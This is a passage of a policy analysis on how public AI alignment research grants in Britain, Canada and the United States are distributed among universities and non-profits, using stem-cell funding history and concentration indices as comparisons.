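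*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) measured how this affected American research. It counted the later papers, from the United States and elsewhere, that cited 16 key papers on stem cells. It did the same for key papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that became a major topic at the same time but was not subject to such a policy. If American scientists fell behind more in stem cells than in RNA interference, the policy was a likely cause.

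American output did fall behind. In 2001 it was about 51% below the level predicted from a comparison with the rest of the world. It was about 59% below in 2002 and 2003, and about 29% below from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 there was no longer a clear gap.

Elite universities accounted for much of the recovery. Output fell by about 33% on average at the 25 highest-ranked American universities, compared with 46% at other American institutions. The top 25 recovered almost completely after 2003, while the others had made up only part of the loss by the end of the study. If each group had originally produced half of the country's papers, these declines would have raised the top group's share to 55%.

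Furman and colleagues concluded from interviews with researchers that the rules hurt most where scientists depended on federal money. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million from donors by 2006, enough to run separate laboratories. State governments also promised money, but it came too late to start the recovery. New Jersey, the first state to give out grants, did so only in December 2005. Scientists without rich donors could instead work with colleagues abroad. Joint papers with foreign researchers fell in 2001 but not afterwards.

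The study counts papers, not grants, so it doesn't measure how the money was divided. It would also miss a laboratory that started an entirely new line of research without citing the early papers. Furman and colleagues admit that uncertainty about the policy, rather than the policy itself, may have put scientists off. When they used other stem cell research as the comparison, only the drop in 2002 and 2003 was clear. That comparison is weaker, though, because scientists could easily move between the two subjects.

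Wisconsin and Geron, which entered the field early with private money, were both among the leading American producers of follow-up papers, along with Harvard, Stanford and Johns Hopkins. Geron, a company, was thus one of the main early contributors to a field that public agencies had been unable to fund.

### Money moving between subjects in Canada

Most changes in what governments fund are slower than these. Parhizkari and Ghiasi (2026), in *Patterns of Research Funding Across Research Subjects*, followed 24 years of grants from Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council. They split each subject's years of funding into an early half and a late half and gave it a trend score:

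T = α log(F₂ ÷ F₁) + (1 − α) log(P₂ ÷ P₁)

F₁ and F₂ are the subject's average yearly funding in the two halves, and P₁ and P₂ are its average yearly number of funded projects. α sets the weight given to funding. A subject scores zero if nothing changes. If the logarithms are natural, a subject whose funding and number of projects both double scores 0.69.

| Subject | All grants | Partnership grants | Discovery grants | Training grants |
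|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social sciences and humanities | 1.60 | 1.74 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Medical sciences | 1.30 | 1.50 | 1.17 | 1.24 |
| Fuel and energy technology | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.92 | −0.45 |
| Theoretical physics and chemistry | −0.39 | 0.81 | −0.01 | −0.88 |

Partnership grants, which pay academics to work with companies, government bodies or non-profits, often grew where other grants did not. In theoretical physics and chemistry, they rose while money for training students fell sharply. To enter a subject through one of these grants, a researcher first has to find a partner, and those with industrial contacts will find one sooner.

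The council's total spending rose over the period, but the number of projects fell, especially after 2017. Parhizkari and Ghiasi write that this may mean a smaller group of researchers is getting the money. Their figures are by subject and do not identify recipients, so larger grants could equally have gone to a wider range of universities. They also cite an earlier finding by Wu that funding became less unequal across 1,971 universities between 2000 and 2013.

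### How alignment differs

When public money arrived in nanotechnology and biodefence, universities had most of the relevant scientists and equipment. In alignment, companies have many of the researchers and nearly all of the most capable models. A university group can study models that anyone may download, but work on the newest ones depends on what a company lets outsiders see, much as stem cell research depended on access to cell lines. A group that already collaborates with an AI company can therefore promise experiments that an equally able group elsewhere cannot, whatever the public funder thinks of either university.

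Specialist non-profits were also working on alignment before governments funded it. They wouldn't have to change subject, so Myers's results suggest they would be among the most likely to apply. Nanotechnology and biodefence had hardly any such organisations, which may be one reason why universities won nearly all the large awards there. Like Harvard in stem cell research, the non-profits also have donors who will pay when the government won't. If a public programme shuts down or changes its rules, as ARIA did when it cancelled its £18 million machine learning award, Redwood Research can carry on with foundation money, whereas a lecturer at a less wealthy university might have to return to their old subject.

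The sums for alignment are also much smaller. The eight biodefence centres received an average of about $44 million each, more than the whole Alignment Project's $36 million. A university will hire professors and put up a building for $44 million, and ARPA's early computing grants were big enough to turn Utah into a leading centre for graphics. A £200,000 grant pays for one or two researchers for a couple of years. Stem cell research is a closer match in size, since federal spending on human embryonic stem cells was only about $24 million in 2005.

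With grants this small, universities will mostly apply with people they already employ whose work is close to the call. Whoever writes the call partly decides which work that is. Economists, for example, would find it much easier to apply to a call that mentions incentives and contracts than to one that asks for experiments on large models. If the effects of a grant fade as quickly as they did at the NIH, many researchers who came from other fields will return to them within five years unless more funding follows. The alignment specialists will remain, so later rounds could be more concentrated in alignment organisations than the first ones.

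## Who has received alignment grants from Britain and Canada

Britain's Alignment Project set out to attract researchers who had never worked on alignment, so it is a good test of whether newcomers can get funding in a new field. The UK AI Security Institute, which runs the fund, says it received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 of them and funded 60, a success rate of about 7.5%. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the winners came from only eight countries.

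The drop from 42 applicant countries to eight winning ones may be fairly ordinary. At a 7.5% success rate, a country that sent two applications had a 14% chance of winning at least one grant, and many of the 42 may have sent no more than two.

The fund rejected about 700 applicants at the first stage, when they had sent only a short form, and another 41 after they had written full proposals. If it favoured incumbents, it probably did so mainly through that form and the people who read it.

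### A short form and a week to read it

In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the UK AI Security Institute asked for up to 500 words on the problem and proposed solution, 500 on deliverables and timing, and 200 on the budget. A small team could write an application this short about as easily as a university with a grants office. Applicants could also submit it before their employer had approved the project.

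Reviewers had one week, from 10 to 17 September 2025, to assess all 800 forms, which at 1,200 words each came to 960,000 words. The institute's research sponsors, the experts who would later help the shortlisted teams, read the forms first, so alignment specialists probably had more influence at this stage than professors from other fields.

The form also asked for a link to the applicant's ORCID, Google Scholar or LinkedIn profile. A Google Scholar profile shows citation counts at the top. Overloaded panel members at the European Research Council looked up these counts as a shortcut, and reviewers with a week to read 800 forms would have been tempted to do the same. The published material does not show whether they did.

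### New to alignment, or new to research

The guidance welcomed applications from everyone, including people "just beginning to explore" the subject, and said the work would need researchers who might never have considered it before. It also told reviewers to look for originality and expect more than incremental improvements.

But applicants also had to list the five most relevant things they and their collaborators had produced, and reviewers judged whether the team had the expertise and track record to deliver. When asked whether career changers without much research experience could apply, the institute replied in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that it would judge each case individually, but approval was less likely without evidence of successful work in the field.

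These rules favour newcomers with a research record in another field over those without one. An economist with 30 years of papers on incentives can list five relevant outputs without having written about AI, while a software engineer who has just left a company to work on alignment may have nothing to list. This disadvantage was a little smaller because applicants could list preprints, patents and products as well as journal papers, and because a collaborator's work counted.

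Applications also had to pass all five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability (whether anyone could use the results) and the team's capacity. On paper, a team needed both an original idea and an adequate record, so a famous name could not make up for a routine idea. That is stricter than what happened at the European Research Council, where highly cited applicants with conventional work did best.

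### Who could hold the money

Each grant had to go to a registered organisation where the lead applicant had an employment contract for the whole project. This ruled out most doctoral students as leads. Independent researchers could apply, and the institute said it would usually pair them with an organisation to manage the grant. Researchers who already had a host still avoided the wait and uncertainty of being paired with one.

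The institute checked applicants' finances and rejected applicants that looked financially unstable. Like the Challenge Fund, the Alignment Project normally paid monthly in arrears, which is hardest on small organisations. The average grant was about £450,000, so a host with an average grant lasting 18 months would have to cover about £25,000 of first-month spending before any money arrived.

Grants could not pay for training, because the institute expected teams to have the skills already. Under the original timetable, projects were to start within about two weeks of signing, which suits a laboratory with staff to spare, but the institute later agreed to allow time for recruitment. A grant ended if its holder moved to another university, which is a bigger risk for young researchers on short contracts than for professors with permanent jobs.

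Some of the financial terms helped poorer applicants. The fund paid 100% of eligible costs, including some overheads, so hosts didn't have to match the grant with their own money. It also offered cloud computing, which few universities can afford at the scale large models require.

A host could submit any number of distinct applications. At the average success rate, an institution that submitted one had a 7.5% chance of winning a grant, and one that submitted ten had a 54% chance of winning at least one. Large universities can gain a lot by submitting many applications, even if reviewers ignore their names.

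Companies faced different terms. They could receive investment in exchange for shares, and British subsidy law could exclude a business that had received more than £315,000 of a certain type of public aid within three years. This was the only rule under which past public money could hurt an application, and it generally did not apply to universities or charities.

Shortlisted teams worked with a research sponsor for three or four weeks on their methods, plans and budgets. This should have helped people who had never written a grant proposal, and 59% of shortlisted teams won grants. But about 95% of the unsuccessful applicants had been rejected before this help began, so it would have done more for inexperienced applicants if it had come before they filled in the first form.

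### Eleven of the sixty

The institute's announcement links to a full list of awardees. Calculating the top institutions' exact share or the Herfindahl index requires that list, but the fund, its partners and the winners' employers have between them described at least 11 of the 60 projects.

| Host or hosts | Leads | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero | Not named | An AI system designed to have no goals of its own |
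| Yale and MIT | Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris | Incentives and information for AI systems |
| Stanford | Eva Silverstein, Surya Ganguli | More predictable training |
| Stanford | Ben Van Roy | A mathematical model of misalignment |
| Stanford | John Duchi | Data needed to learn people's honest preferences |
| ELLIS Institute Tübingen | Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko, Jonas Geiping | Models that notice when someone is testing them |
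| Toulouse and Northwestern | Alex Smolin, Piotr Dworczak | Economic design of human–AI interactions |
| Toronto | Zhijing Jin | Game theory for groups of AI agents |
| Toronto | Yonatan Kahn | Physics data as a test of how AI learns |
| Alberta | Linglong Kong | Whether retraining can correct bad behaviour |
| Alberta | Bei Jiang | Estimating the risk of very rare failures |

These 11 are not a random sample, because the institute chose three of them to illustrate the range of its portfolio, and the rest are known because an employer or a co-funder wanted publicity. None of the 11 has a British host, but some of the other 49 very probably do.

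They do put a floor under the concentration. Stanford has at least three grants, since Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* adds two to the one that the institute described. Toronto and Alberta have at least two each. The top three institutions therefore hold at least 7 of the 60 grants, or 12%. If every other grant went to a different institution, the Herfindahl index would be

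H = (3² + 2² + 2² + 53 × 1²) ÷ 60² = 70 ÷ 3,600 = 0.019

The lowest possible index for 60 grants is 0.017. The true figure could be much higher than 0.019, because the remaining 49 grants could include several to the same university. Three grants is still a lot for one applicant, since at the average success rate a university would have to submit 40 applications to expect that many. Stanford probably submitted far fewer, which would mean its proposals were better than average, its name helped, or both.

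The money could also be more concentrated than the grants are, because individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. If 15 projects received the maximum, for example, they would take 56% of the £27 million, leaving an average of £267,000 for the other 45. The Tübingen project is probably one of the larger ones. It funds five full-time researchers for two years, according to the ELLIS Institute (2026), which would cost £450,000 even at £45,000 per person per year.

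Universities host nine of the 11 projects, and several of their leads come from economics, physics or statistics. TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026), for instance, announces a grant to two economists. This pattern fits the research on peer review, which would predict that respected academics from neighbouring fields do well in a competition that requires both originality and a track record.

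The Tübingen team shows that a new laboratory can win a grant. Andriushchenko joined the institute in September 2025, the month of the deadline, and Abdelnabi followed in October. They had some support, since Geiping had been there for two years and all three also have posts at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

A few winners have also received foundation money. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, included Ganguli in a $15.7 million round of grants for alignment research on deep learning. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), a paper on training models to behave well before their final tuning, credits both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving. Both cases fit the forecast that people who win private money go on to win public money, but two cases are weak evidence of how common this is, and the paper does not show which grant came first.

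### Yoshua Bengio and LawZero

LawZero is the only non-profit of its kind among the 11. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, launched it in June 2025, less than two months before the Alignment Project opened. It had almost no record of its own, though Bengio's was one of the strongest in the field. Whether LawZero counts as an established institution therefore depends on whether it is judged by its own record or by his.

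Bengio is also one of the Alignment Project's seven expert advisers. The UK AI Security Institute says the advisers guide the fund's direction and research focus, while the government said in its announcement that the advisory board leads the project.

The published rules give advisers no part in judging applications. According to the institute's answers to applicants, a panel assesses the full proposals and a selection board then makes the funding decisions. The institute keeps research sponsors off the panel so that they cannot argue for teams they have helped, and it considers conflicts of interest from the first stage onwards. The rules do not cover applications from an adviser's own organisation, and nothing in them suggests that Bengio took part in the decision on LawZero.

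Other advisers also work at organisations in the field. Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, Sydney Levine is a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Zico Kolter heads Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department. There are so few alignment experts that a fund can hardly avoid such ties. Advisers can still affect who wins without seeing any applications, because the research priorities they help set will suit some applicants better than others.

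### What the companies paid for

The fund has 16 backers, including government bodies, foundations, venture investors and four companies: OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. It started with about £15 million and reached £27 million in February 2026, when OpenAI, Microsoft and several others joined.

OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the £27 million total and nearly half of the new money. Amazon contributed £5 million in cloud credits, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). If the total includes those credits, the two companies supplied 39% of it. The February announcements gave no amounts for Anthropic or Microsoft.

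OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's money does not influence the selection process and only increases the number of "already-vetted" projects the fund can support. The dates are consistent with this, since the institute planned to finish its shortlist in September 2025 and make decisions in November, and OpenAI announced its grant in February 2026.

However, the fund's rules allow each funder to review and score applications by its own criteria, so a company could choose which approved projects to pay for without changing which ones the panel approved. OpenAI's statement suggests that it did not do this, but there is no outside check on the statement or on the other backers' choices.

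The extra £12 million may have made the grants less concentrated. At £450,000 per project, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects, and the extra money for another 27. If the best-known applicants ranked near the top, the added money would have gone mostly to applicants further down. If it went into larger grants for projects already selected, it would have made the funding more concentrated.

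The sums were large for the field at the time. Transformer, a news site funded mainly by Open Philanthropy, calculated in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* that the foundation had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The Alignment Project's $36 million is three times that, although foundation spending has grown quickly since. It was probably the largest alignment fund that academics without foundation contacts had ever been able to apply to.

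### The second round that did not come

In February 2026, the UK government and its AI Security Institute said that a second round would open that summer. In March, the institute's *Our priority research areas* still said that applications were expected to reopen then. By August, the institute's page for the fund, *The Alignment Project*, said that the institute was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026 but expected to run "further academic grant programs". No second round appears to have opened since.

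Unsuccessful applicants therefore had no similar competition to enter a year later. The institute had told them that they could revise their proposals for later rounds, and it had encouraged people who failed in its earlier schemes to apply to this one. That policy was sensible, because much of the Matthew effect in the Dutch data came from rejected applicants who stopped applying. But the institute gave the applicants it rejected no individual feedback.

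The winners are better placed to get future funding. They can ask for more money for their projects, though the institute does not guarantee it, and many of them will have alignment papers to cite by the time another call opens. An economist who won a grant in 2025 will be able to apply as an alignment researcher in 2027, while an equally good economist who narrowly lost will have to apply as a newcomer again.

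If the institute restricts its next programmes to academics, independent researchers and companies may also lose access to its funding. "Academic" may not be meant that strictly, since the institute's Challenge Fund accepts non-profits as well as universities. The larger specialist non-profits can rely on their donors in any case. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist when the Alignment Project began, now leads one of them, Resolution.

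### Canada's grants and its three institutes

Canada paid for its share of the Alignment Project through CIFAR, a research organisation that runs the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme. CIFAR also manages much of the country's support for AI researchers. Since 2017, Canada has built its AI strategy around three national institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. CIFAR funds selected researchers at all three as Canada CIFAR AI Chairs.

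The safety programme's council includes people from all three of these institutes, and its co-directors, Catherine Régis and Nicolas Papernot, hold CIFAR chairs at Mila and Vector.

Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, describes four Canadian projects in the Alignment Project. Each gets C$165,000 (roughly £90,000) for one year, with computing and expert support, and may get a second year of funding. Even over two years, a Canadian grant would be less than half the fund's average grant.

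Three of the four leads are CIFAR chairs: Kong and Jiang at Amii, and Jin at Vector. Amii (2026) says that the fourth, Kahn, is a chair at Vector too, but CIFAR describes Kahn only as a professor at the University of Toronto. So either 75% or 100% of these grants went to people whom CIFAR was already funding. By university, the Herfindahl index is

H = (2² + 2²) ÷ 4² = 0.5

The lowest possible figure for four grants is 0.25. None of the four went to Mila, although Bengio founded it.

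Whether this is surprising depends on who applied. If CIFAR chairs submitted half of the fundable Canadian applications, a random draw would give them at least three of the four grants 31% of the time. If they submitted only a fifth, the chance would be less than 3%. The higher share is quite plausible, because there are more than 100 chairs and CIFAR appoints them for being among the country's leading AI researchers.

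It is also unclear how much say CIFAR had in choosing the four. The Alignment Project let each funder apply its own criteria, and CIFAR's money went to researchers in Canada. A national funder in an international coalition can therefore lengthen the list of countries while choosing from a small group of researchers at home.

The four grants brought the Canadian programme to 16 projects. The earlier 12 cover a wider range of safety problems, such as faked evidence in court and AI that works less well in some languages. Researchers outside the three institutes may find it easier to win grants for those subjects, where lawyers and linguists have expertise that machine learning laboratories lack.

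## Who can win American alignment money

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) opened a programme for AI safety research more than two years before Britain's Alignment Project. Like the British project, it had foundations as partners, in this case Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, both funded mainly by Tuna and Moskovitz. The programme, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $20 million in two rounds, with proposals due in May 2023 and January 2024.

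American universities and research non-profits could apply, but companies could not, so a safety non-profit such as Redwood Research could probably have led a project. Universities could submit any number of proposals, but each researcher could join only one per round and hold at most two awards in all. NSF also barred the two foundations' employees from taking part in any proposal, even unpaid.

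In the first round, NSF spent $10.9 million on 11 projects, about $1 million each. The projects name 15 institutions, all of them universities or university research institutes. Pennsylvania, Berkeley and Illinois appear twice and the other 12 once, which makes 18 places. Counted by places, the Herfindahl index is

H = (3 × 2² + 12 × 1²) ÷ 18² = 24 ÷ 324 = 0.074

The lowest possible index for 18 places is 0.056, so no single university dominated. But elite universities did very well as a group. The Association of American Universities, a group of leading research universities, had 69 American members in 2023, and they hold 14 of the 18 places, or 78%. Counted the same way, Russell Group universities held 53% of the places in Britain's Systemic AI Safety Grants, although the group has far fewer members and Britain is a much smaller country.

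No independent safety non-profit appears among the 15. This may have more to do with the subject than with the reviewers. Applicants had to define precisely what safety meant for their whole system, state the conditions under which it would hold, and explain how they would test it. If a proposal lacked any of these parts, NSF returned it without review. Engineers who build controllers for cars and robots already work this way. This is much harder for a language model, because nobody can write an exact specification of honesty. NSF also excluded research on defending systems against attackers.

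Most of the winning projects are about vehicles, robots, power systems or general methods for such machines. Only two are explicitly about generative AI, one at Harvard and the other at UCLA and Illinois. The programme therefore favoured established researchers in control engineering and formal verification, few of whom would have called their work alignment research.

These 11 projects came from only the first round. NSF planned to spend another $10 million on about nine awards in the second round, so the full list of winners could look different. The agency has since archived the call, and its main effort in this area is now AI Forge.

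### From foundation partners to defence partners

AI Forge grew out of the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness (keeping a system working under attack). NSF is a partner, as is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests AI models. The entry rules are in *About AI Forge*, published by GovSignals, which runs the programme's online platform.

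| | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | AI Forge, first cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Who could lead | Universities and research non-profits | Universities and military academies |
| Proposals per university | No limit | One |
| Largest budget | $1.5m | $1.5m |
| Longest project | Four years | One year |
| Defence against attackers | Excluded | One of three subjects |

The centre recently changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after President Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) covers the order's effects at NASA. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's duties as testing models, helping to write standards and working with industry. They do not include making grants, whereas its British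 counterpart runs several grant schemes. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. The move may therefore matter less for AI Forge than a change at DARPA or NSF would.

### Who sets the questions and who picks the winners

AI companies helped decide what AI Forge would fund. At a DARPA workshop in January 2026, eight of them and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies agreed on a list of research challenges. In its account of the workshop, DARPA mentions other government participants but no universities, although universities were to do the research.

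The first list had 15 challenges, five in each subject. Several were alignment research in the strict sense. One was to build models that notice when they are unsure what their operators want and stop to ask. Another was to design tests that predict how an AI agent will behave in real use, even if the agent can learn to recognise a test. Others were closer to ordinary computer security, such as protecting training data from tampering.

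In June 2026, DARPA asked universities to describe what they could do, and gave them three weeks to reply. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) accepted only one response per university, and the vice president for research or someone of similar rank had to authorise it. The University of Colorado Boulder's research office collected information from across the campus for a joint reply, according to its *NSF-DARPA Request for Information*.

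DARPA's questions suggest that it values past achievements, partnerships with defence contractors and the ability to do classified work. It also asked whether the university had ever signed a government subcontract within 30 days of selection. A university that has worked for the Pentagon for decades would have good answers to all of these questions, while one that has done excellent interpretability work with foundation money might have a good answer only to the question about past achievements.

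However, DARPA used the replies to list interested universities, not to award money. GovSignals notes that a university can join the AI Forge forum without holding a federal contract. The non-profit Riverside Research then sends the call to the forum's members. Each applicant writes a five-page abstract, and a governing council picks some applicants to present their ideas at a "Pitch Day". The council then chooses the winners, and Riverside negotiates their contracts. Each project lasts 12 months and ends with a demonstration to the council.

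DARPA leads this council and NSF co-leads it, according to *Frontier AI for National Security*, a talk by the programme's manager (Marge, 2026). Who wins will therefore probably depend less on whom one person knows than it does under the usual ARPA model, though the council's members may know many of the same people.

The companies form a scientific advisory board and are to provide computing and access to their models. They can influence who wins without voting. The challenges change every six months, and a laboratory that already works with an AI company is more likely to learn what the company will want studied next. DARPA also warned universities that it might show their June replies to company representatives. The companies benefit too, because AI Forge's members are to share the intellectual property, and DARPA advertises the programme to companies as a way to draw on university talent.

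Riverside is itself an established defence organisation. Govly's *Specialized Engineering Support Delivery Order Awarded to Riverside Research Institute* shows that it won a $4.3 million engineering order from the Air Force in April 2026. The universities will be Riverside's subcontractors, so measuring concentration only from the government's direct contracts could make AI Forge look like a programme with one recipient.

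### One entry per university

AI Forge's most unusual rule is that each university may submit only one abstract per cycle, on one challenge, so Carnegie Mellon gets as many entries as Capitol Technology University. The Alignment Project had no such limit.

Suppose 129 universities each submit an abstract, and ten of them are elite. If all had the same chance, the ten would win about 8% of the awards. To win half, each elite university would have to be about 12 times as likely to succeed as each of the others.

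A large university can still send a better abstract, because it has more ideas to choose from. If ten of 11 equally able research groups are at one university and the 11th is at another, the best of their 11 ideas will come from the large university ten times out of 11. If its administrators can recognise that idea, the rule stops the university from winning several awards but barely reduces its chance of winning one.

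The rule also moves part of the selection inside universities. Researchers may send abstracts to Riverside themselves, but each abstract needs an endorsement letter signed by the administration. If Riverside receives more than one from a university, it will have only the first valid one evaluated, so a well-run research office will hold an internal contest. A junior researcher may then have to beat the university's best-known professors before anyone outside sees the idea. These contests leave no public record of who lost.

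Universities can get around the limit by joining other universities' teams. A researcher can co-lead any number of abstracts without using up their own university's allowance. At a 10% success rate, a university with its own abstract and a place on five others would have a 47% chance of being on at least one winning team. A list of AI Forge's lead universities will therefore understate the concentration if the same few universities are partners on many projects. NSF's older programme, by contrast, strictly limited individuals but not universities.

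The Herfindahl index by lead university will be as low as it can be in any one cycle, because no university can lead two projects. A low figure will therefore not show whether the council was fair. The index will only become informative over several cycles. With four awards in each of four cycles, it would be 0.06 if all 16 went to different universities and 0.25 if the same four won every time. GovSignals confirms that unsuccessful universities may apply again, but does not say in its published answers whether winners must sit out a cycle.

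The budget cap also spreads the money. DARPA initially described projects costing $750,000 to $3 million or more, but it set the first cycle's limit at $1.5 million. That is still about two and a half times the average Alignment Project grant, for a project that lasts only a year. Computing does not count towards the limit, which helps universities without a large cluster.

### Who may lead, and who can afford to

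Only a university or a military academy can lead an AI Forge project. Specialist non-profits can't, even Redwood Research, which specialises in AI control, one of the programme's three subjects. According to GovSignals' answers, a university can bring in partners if Riverside approves, so a non-profit might still do much of the work. But the university would hold the contract, and because each university gets only one entry, the non-profit would first have to find a university willing to use that entry on its idea.

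The programme excludes some powerful incumbents more completely. National laboratories, other federally funded research centres and the large defence laboratories attached to universities cannot take part even as partners. Johns Hopkins can apply, for instance, but its Applied Physics Laboratory, which does a great deal of military research, cannot be involved. In June, DARPA had asked universities to list their agreements with laboratories of this kind, but by the first call those agreements were of no use to applicants.

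DARPA's earlier interpretability programme, Explainable AI, suggests how much difference the university rule makes. It began in 2017 and was open to companies and independent institutes. Universities led seven of the 11 teams that built explainable systems, and Raytheon BBN, Charles River Analytics, PARC and SRI International led the other four. If AI Forge had the same kinds of applicants, the rule would shift about a third of the lead roles to universities, mostly from companies and contract research institutes. The share might be larger now, because the safety non-profits hardly existed in 2017.

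Project leaders and co-leaders must be American citizens or permanent residents. A researcher on an H-1B work visa can serve as technical lead but cannot officially lead the project. The rule will mostly affect people who came to the United States recently, so it will affect younger researchers more than senior ones. It also hurts small departments more than large ones. If three in ten relevant researchers did not qualify, a department with two relevant researchers would have a 9% chance of having nobody who could lead, while a department with ten would have a chance of less than one in 100,000.

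The main leader must spend at least a fifth of their time on the project, which should discourage famous professors from lending their names to other people's work. Co-leaders have no minimum, but reviewers will consider whether they have promised enough time.

Universities must generally pay for their own travel to Pitch Day. The amount is trivial beside a $1.5 million award, and teams can present online, though GovSignals' guidance strongly encourages them to come in person. It matters more whether universities will gain by adding their own money to the project. NSF prohibited voluntary contributions in its older programme, which kept rich universities from using them to improve their chances. When applicants asked whether AI Forge required a contribution, they were referred to the selection criteria. If contributions do count there, a university with a large endowment has an advantage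 unrelated to its research.

The short timetable may matter more than any of these rules, since a new professor without a team could spend half the year recruiting researchers. Teams should also be nearly final by the time of the award, so the programme favours existing groups, whichever university they belong to.

### The 129 institutions

By late August 2026, GovSignals listed 129 institutions as participants, close to the "nearly 130" responses that DARPA reported receiving in June. Harvard, MIT, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon are on the list, and so are Dakota State, Central Connecticut State and the University of North Georgia, which rarely win large AI grants. The list also includes 12 of the 15 institutions in the first round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, if the University of Nebraska System is counted as its Lincoln campus.

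Some elite universities are not on the list, including Princeton, Caltech, Duke, the University of Washington and Stanford, which has at least three Alignment Project grants. They may have missed the three-week deadline or disliked the terms. DARPA had told universities unwilling to share intellectual property not to respond. The absent universities could still join later.

In 2023, 53 of the 129 universities on the list (41%) belonged to the Association of American Universities. If the council picked five winners at random, the chance that all five would be members is about 1%. Such a result would therefore be good evidence that the selection favoured elite universities or that their abstracts were better, but it would not show which. The comparison is imperfect because some universities on the list may not have submitted an abstract.

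The first cycle had closed by late August, but in the following months there were no published winners to compare with this baseline. DARPA's programme page listed none in late October, and GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, the forum's home page, listed none in late November.

That page gives the agenda for a second cycle, with nine challenges instead of 15. They include keeping control of AI systems that do research on their own and, under a fourth subject called "AI assurance", checking scientific results that human experts can no longer judge. In late November the page still listed the schedule as due on 23 October.

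### Other federal money, and Congress

AI Forge is small compared with what the government spends on using AI. DARPA expects to make "several" AI Forge awards a year. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects in the first year of the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research and is not an alignment programme. A university that wants to expand its AI research therefore has many more chances to win money for applying AI than for making it controllable.

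Congress could change this, but not every AI safety bill would fund research. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would set up a programme at the Department of Energy to test companies' advanced models. As introduced, the bill is mainly about testing, so it would create work for evaluators rather than grants for alignment researchers.

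The CREATE AI Act, reintroduced in the House the same year, would help researchers more directly by making the National AI Research Resource permanent. This NSF-led program gives researchers computing, data and access to models. Both universities and non-profits could use it. This might reduce the advantage of laboratories that have their own clusters or contacts at an AI company, but non-profits would still need to find money for salaries elsewhere.

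A bill that authorises research grants may not lead to any, because Congress provides the money in a separate law. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised about $15.6 billion for NSF in 2024, but Congress provided about $9.1 billion. The rules on who can apply could affect concentration more than the amount of money does. Safety non-profits could lead projects if a bill adopted the rules of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, but under AI Forge's rules the same money would go through universities. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

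## Whether concentration raises or lowers research quality

One AI Forge project can receive up to $1.5 million for a year's work, enough to fund about 12 of the C$165,000 grants that Canadian researchers received through the Alignment Project. Whether one large project would produce better research than 12 small ones depends mainly on how much a team must spend before it can do useful work, and on how much additional money improves that work.

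Supporters of large grants point out that some costs don't grow with the number of projects. A laboratory can use the same computers, engineers and administrators for many experiments. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* adds that small groups often have too few people to learn from one another. Steady funding also makes it easier to recruit good researchers and let them try something risky.

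One argument against concentrating funding is that researchers have limited time. Someone who leads 30 people spends much of the week managing them and raising money for their salaries. Another is that a sensible laboratory funds its best ideas first, so extra money goes to weaker ones. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 92 papers and found that the vast majority favoured spreading money out, although 28 of them were opinion pieces, blog posts or similar.

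Large grants save less administrative work than they seem to. A funder manages fewer contracts if it makes one grant of £1 million instead of ten of £100,000, but more applicants then write proposals that are rejected. If each of the 800 short forms for the Alignment Project took three days, applicants spent about 11 working years on them, more than 90% of it on proposals that failed.

### One million pounds and two laboratories

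Suppose that a laboratory's output Q is the square root of its money M, in millions of pounds:

Q = √M

If a laboratory's output is proportional to the square root of its funding, two laboratories with £500,000 each produce about 1.41 times as much as one with £1 million. By the same formula, 100 laboratories with £10,000 each would produce ten times as much as the single laboratory, which is unrealistic because £10,000 is too little to hire a researcher.

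The formula leaves out fixed costs. If no useful experiment costs less than £700,000, the two laboratories with £500,000 each produce nothing, while the single laboratory still produces 1.00.

With a larger budget, though, a fixed cost does not justify making only one or two grants. Under the same assumptions, a funder with £27 million, the size of the Alignment Project, gets nothing from 60 equal grants of £450,000, 5.2 units of output from a single grant of the whole budget, and 32 from 38 grants of about £710,000, just above the minimum. If setting up instead uses up a fixed sum F, and only the rest of the grant produces results, output per pound is highest when each grant is twice F. A team that needs £50,000 to get started should then receive £100,000, and one that needs £500,000 should receive £1 million.

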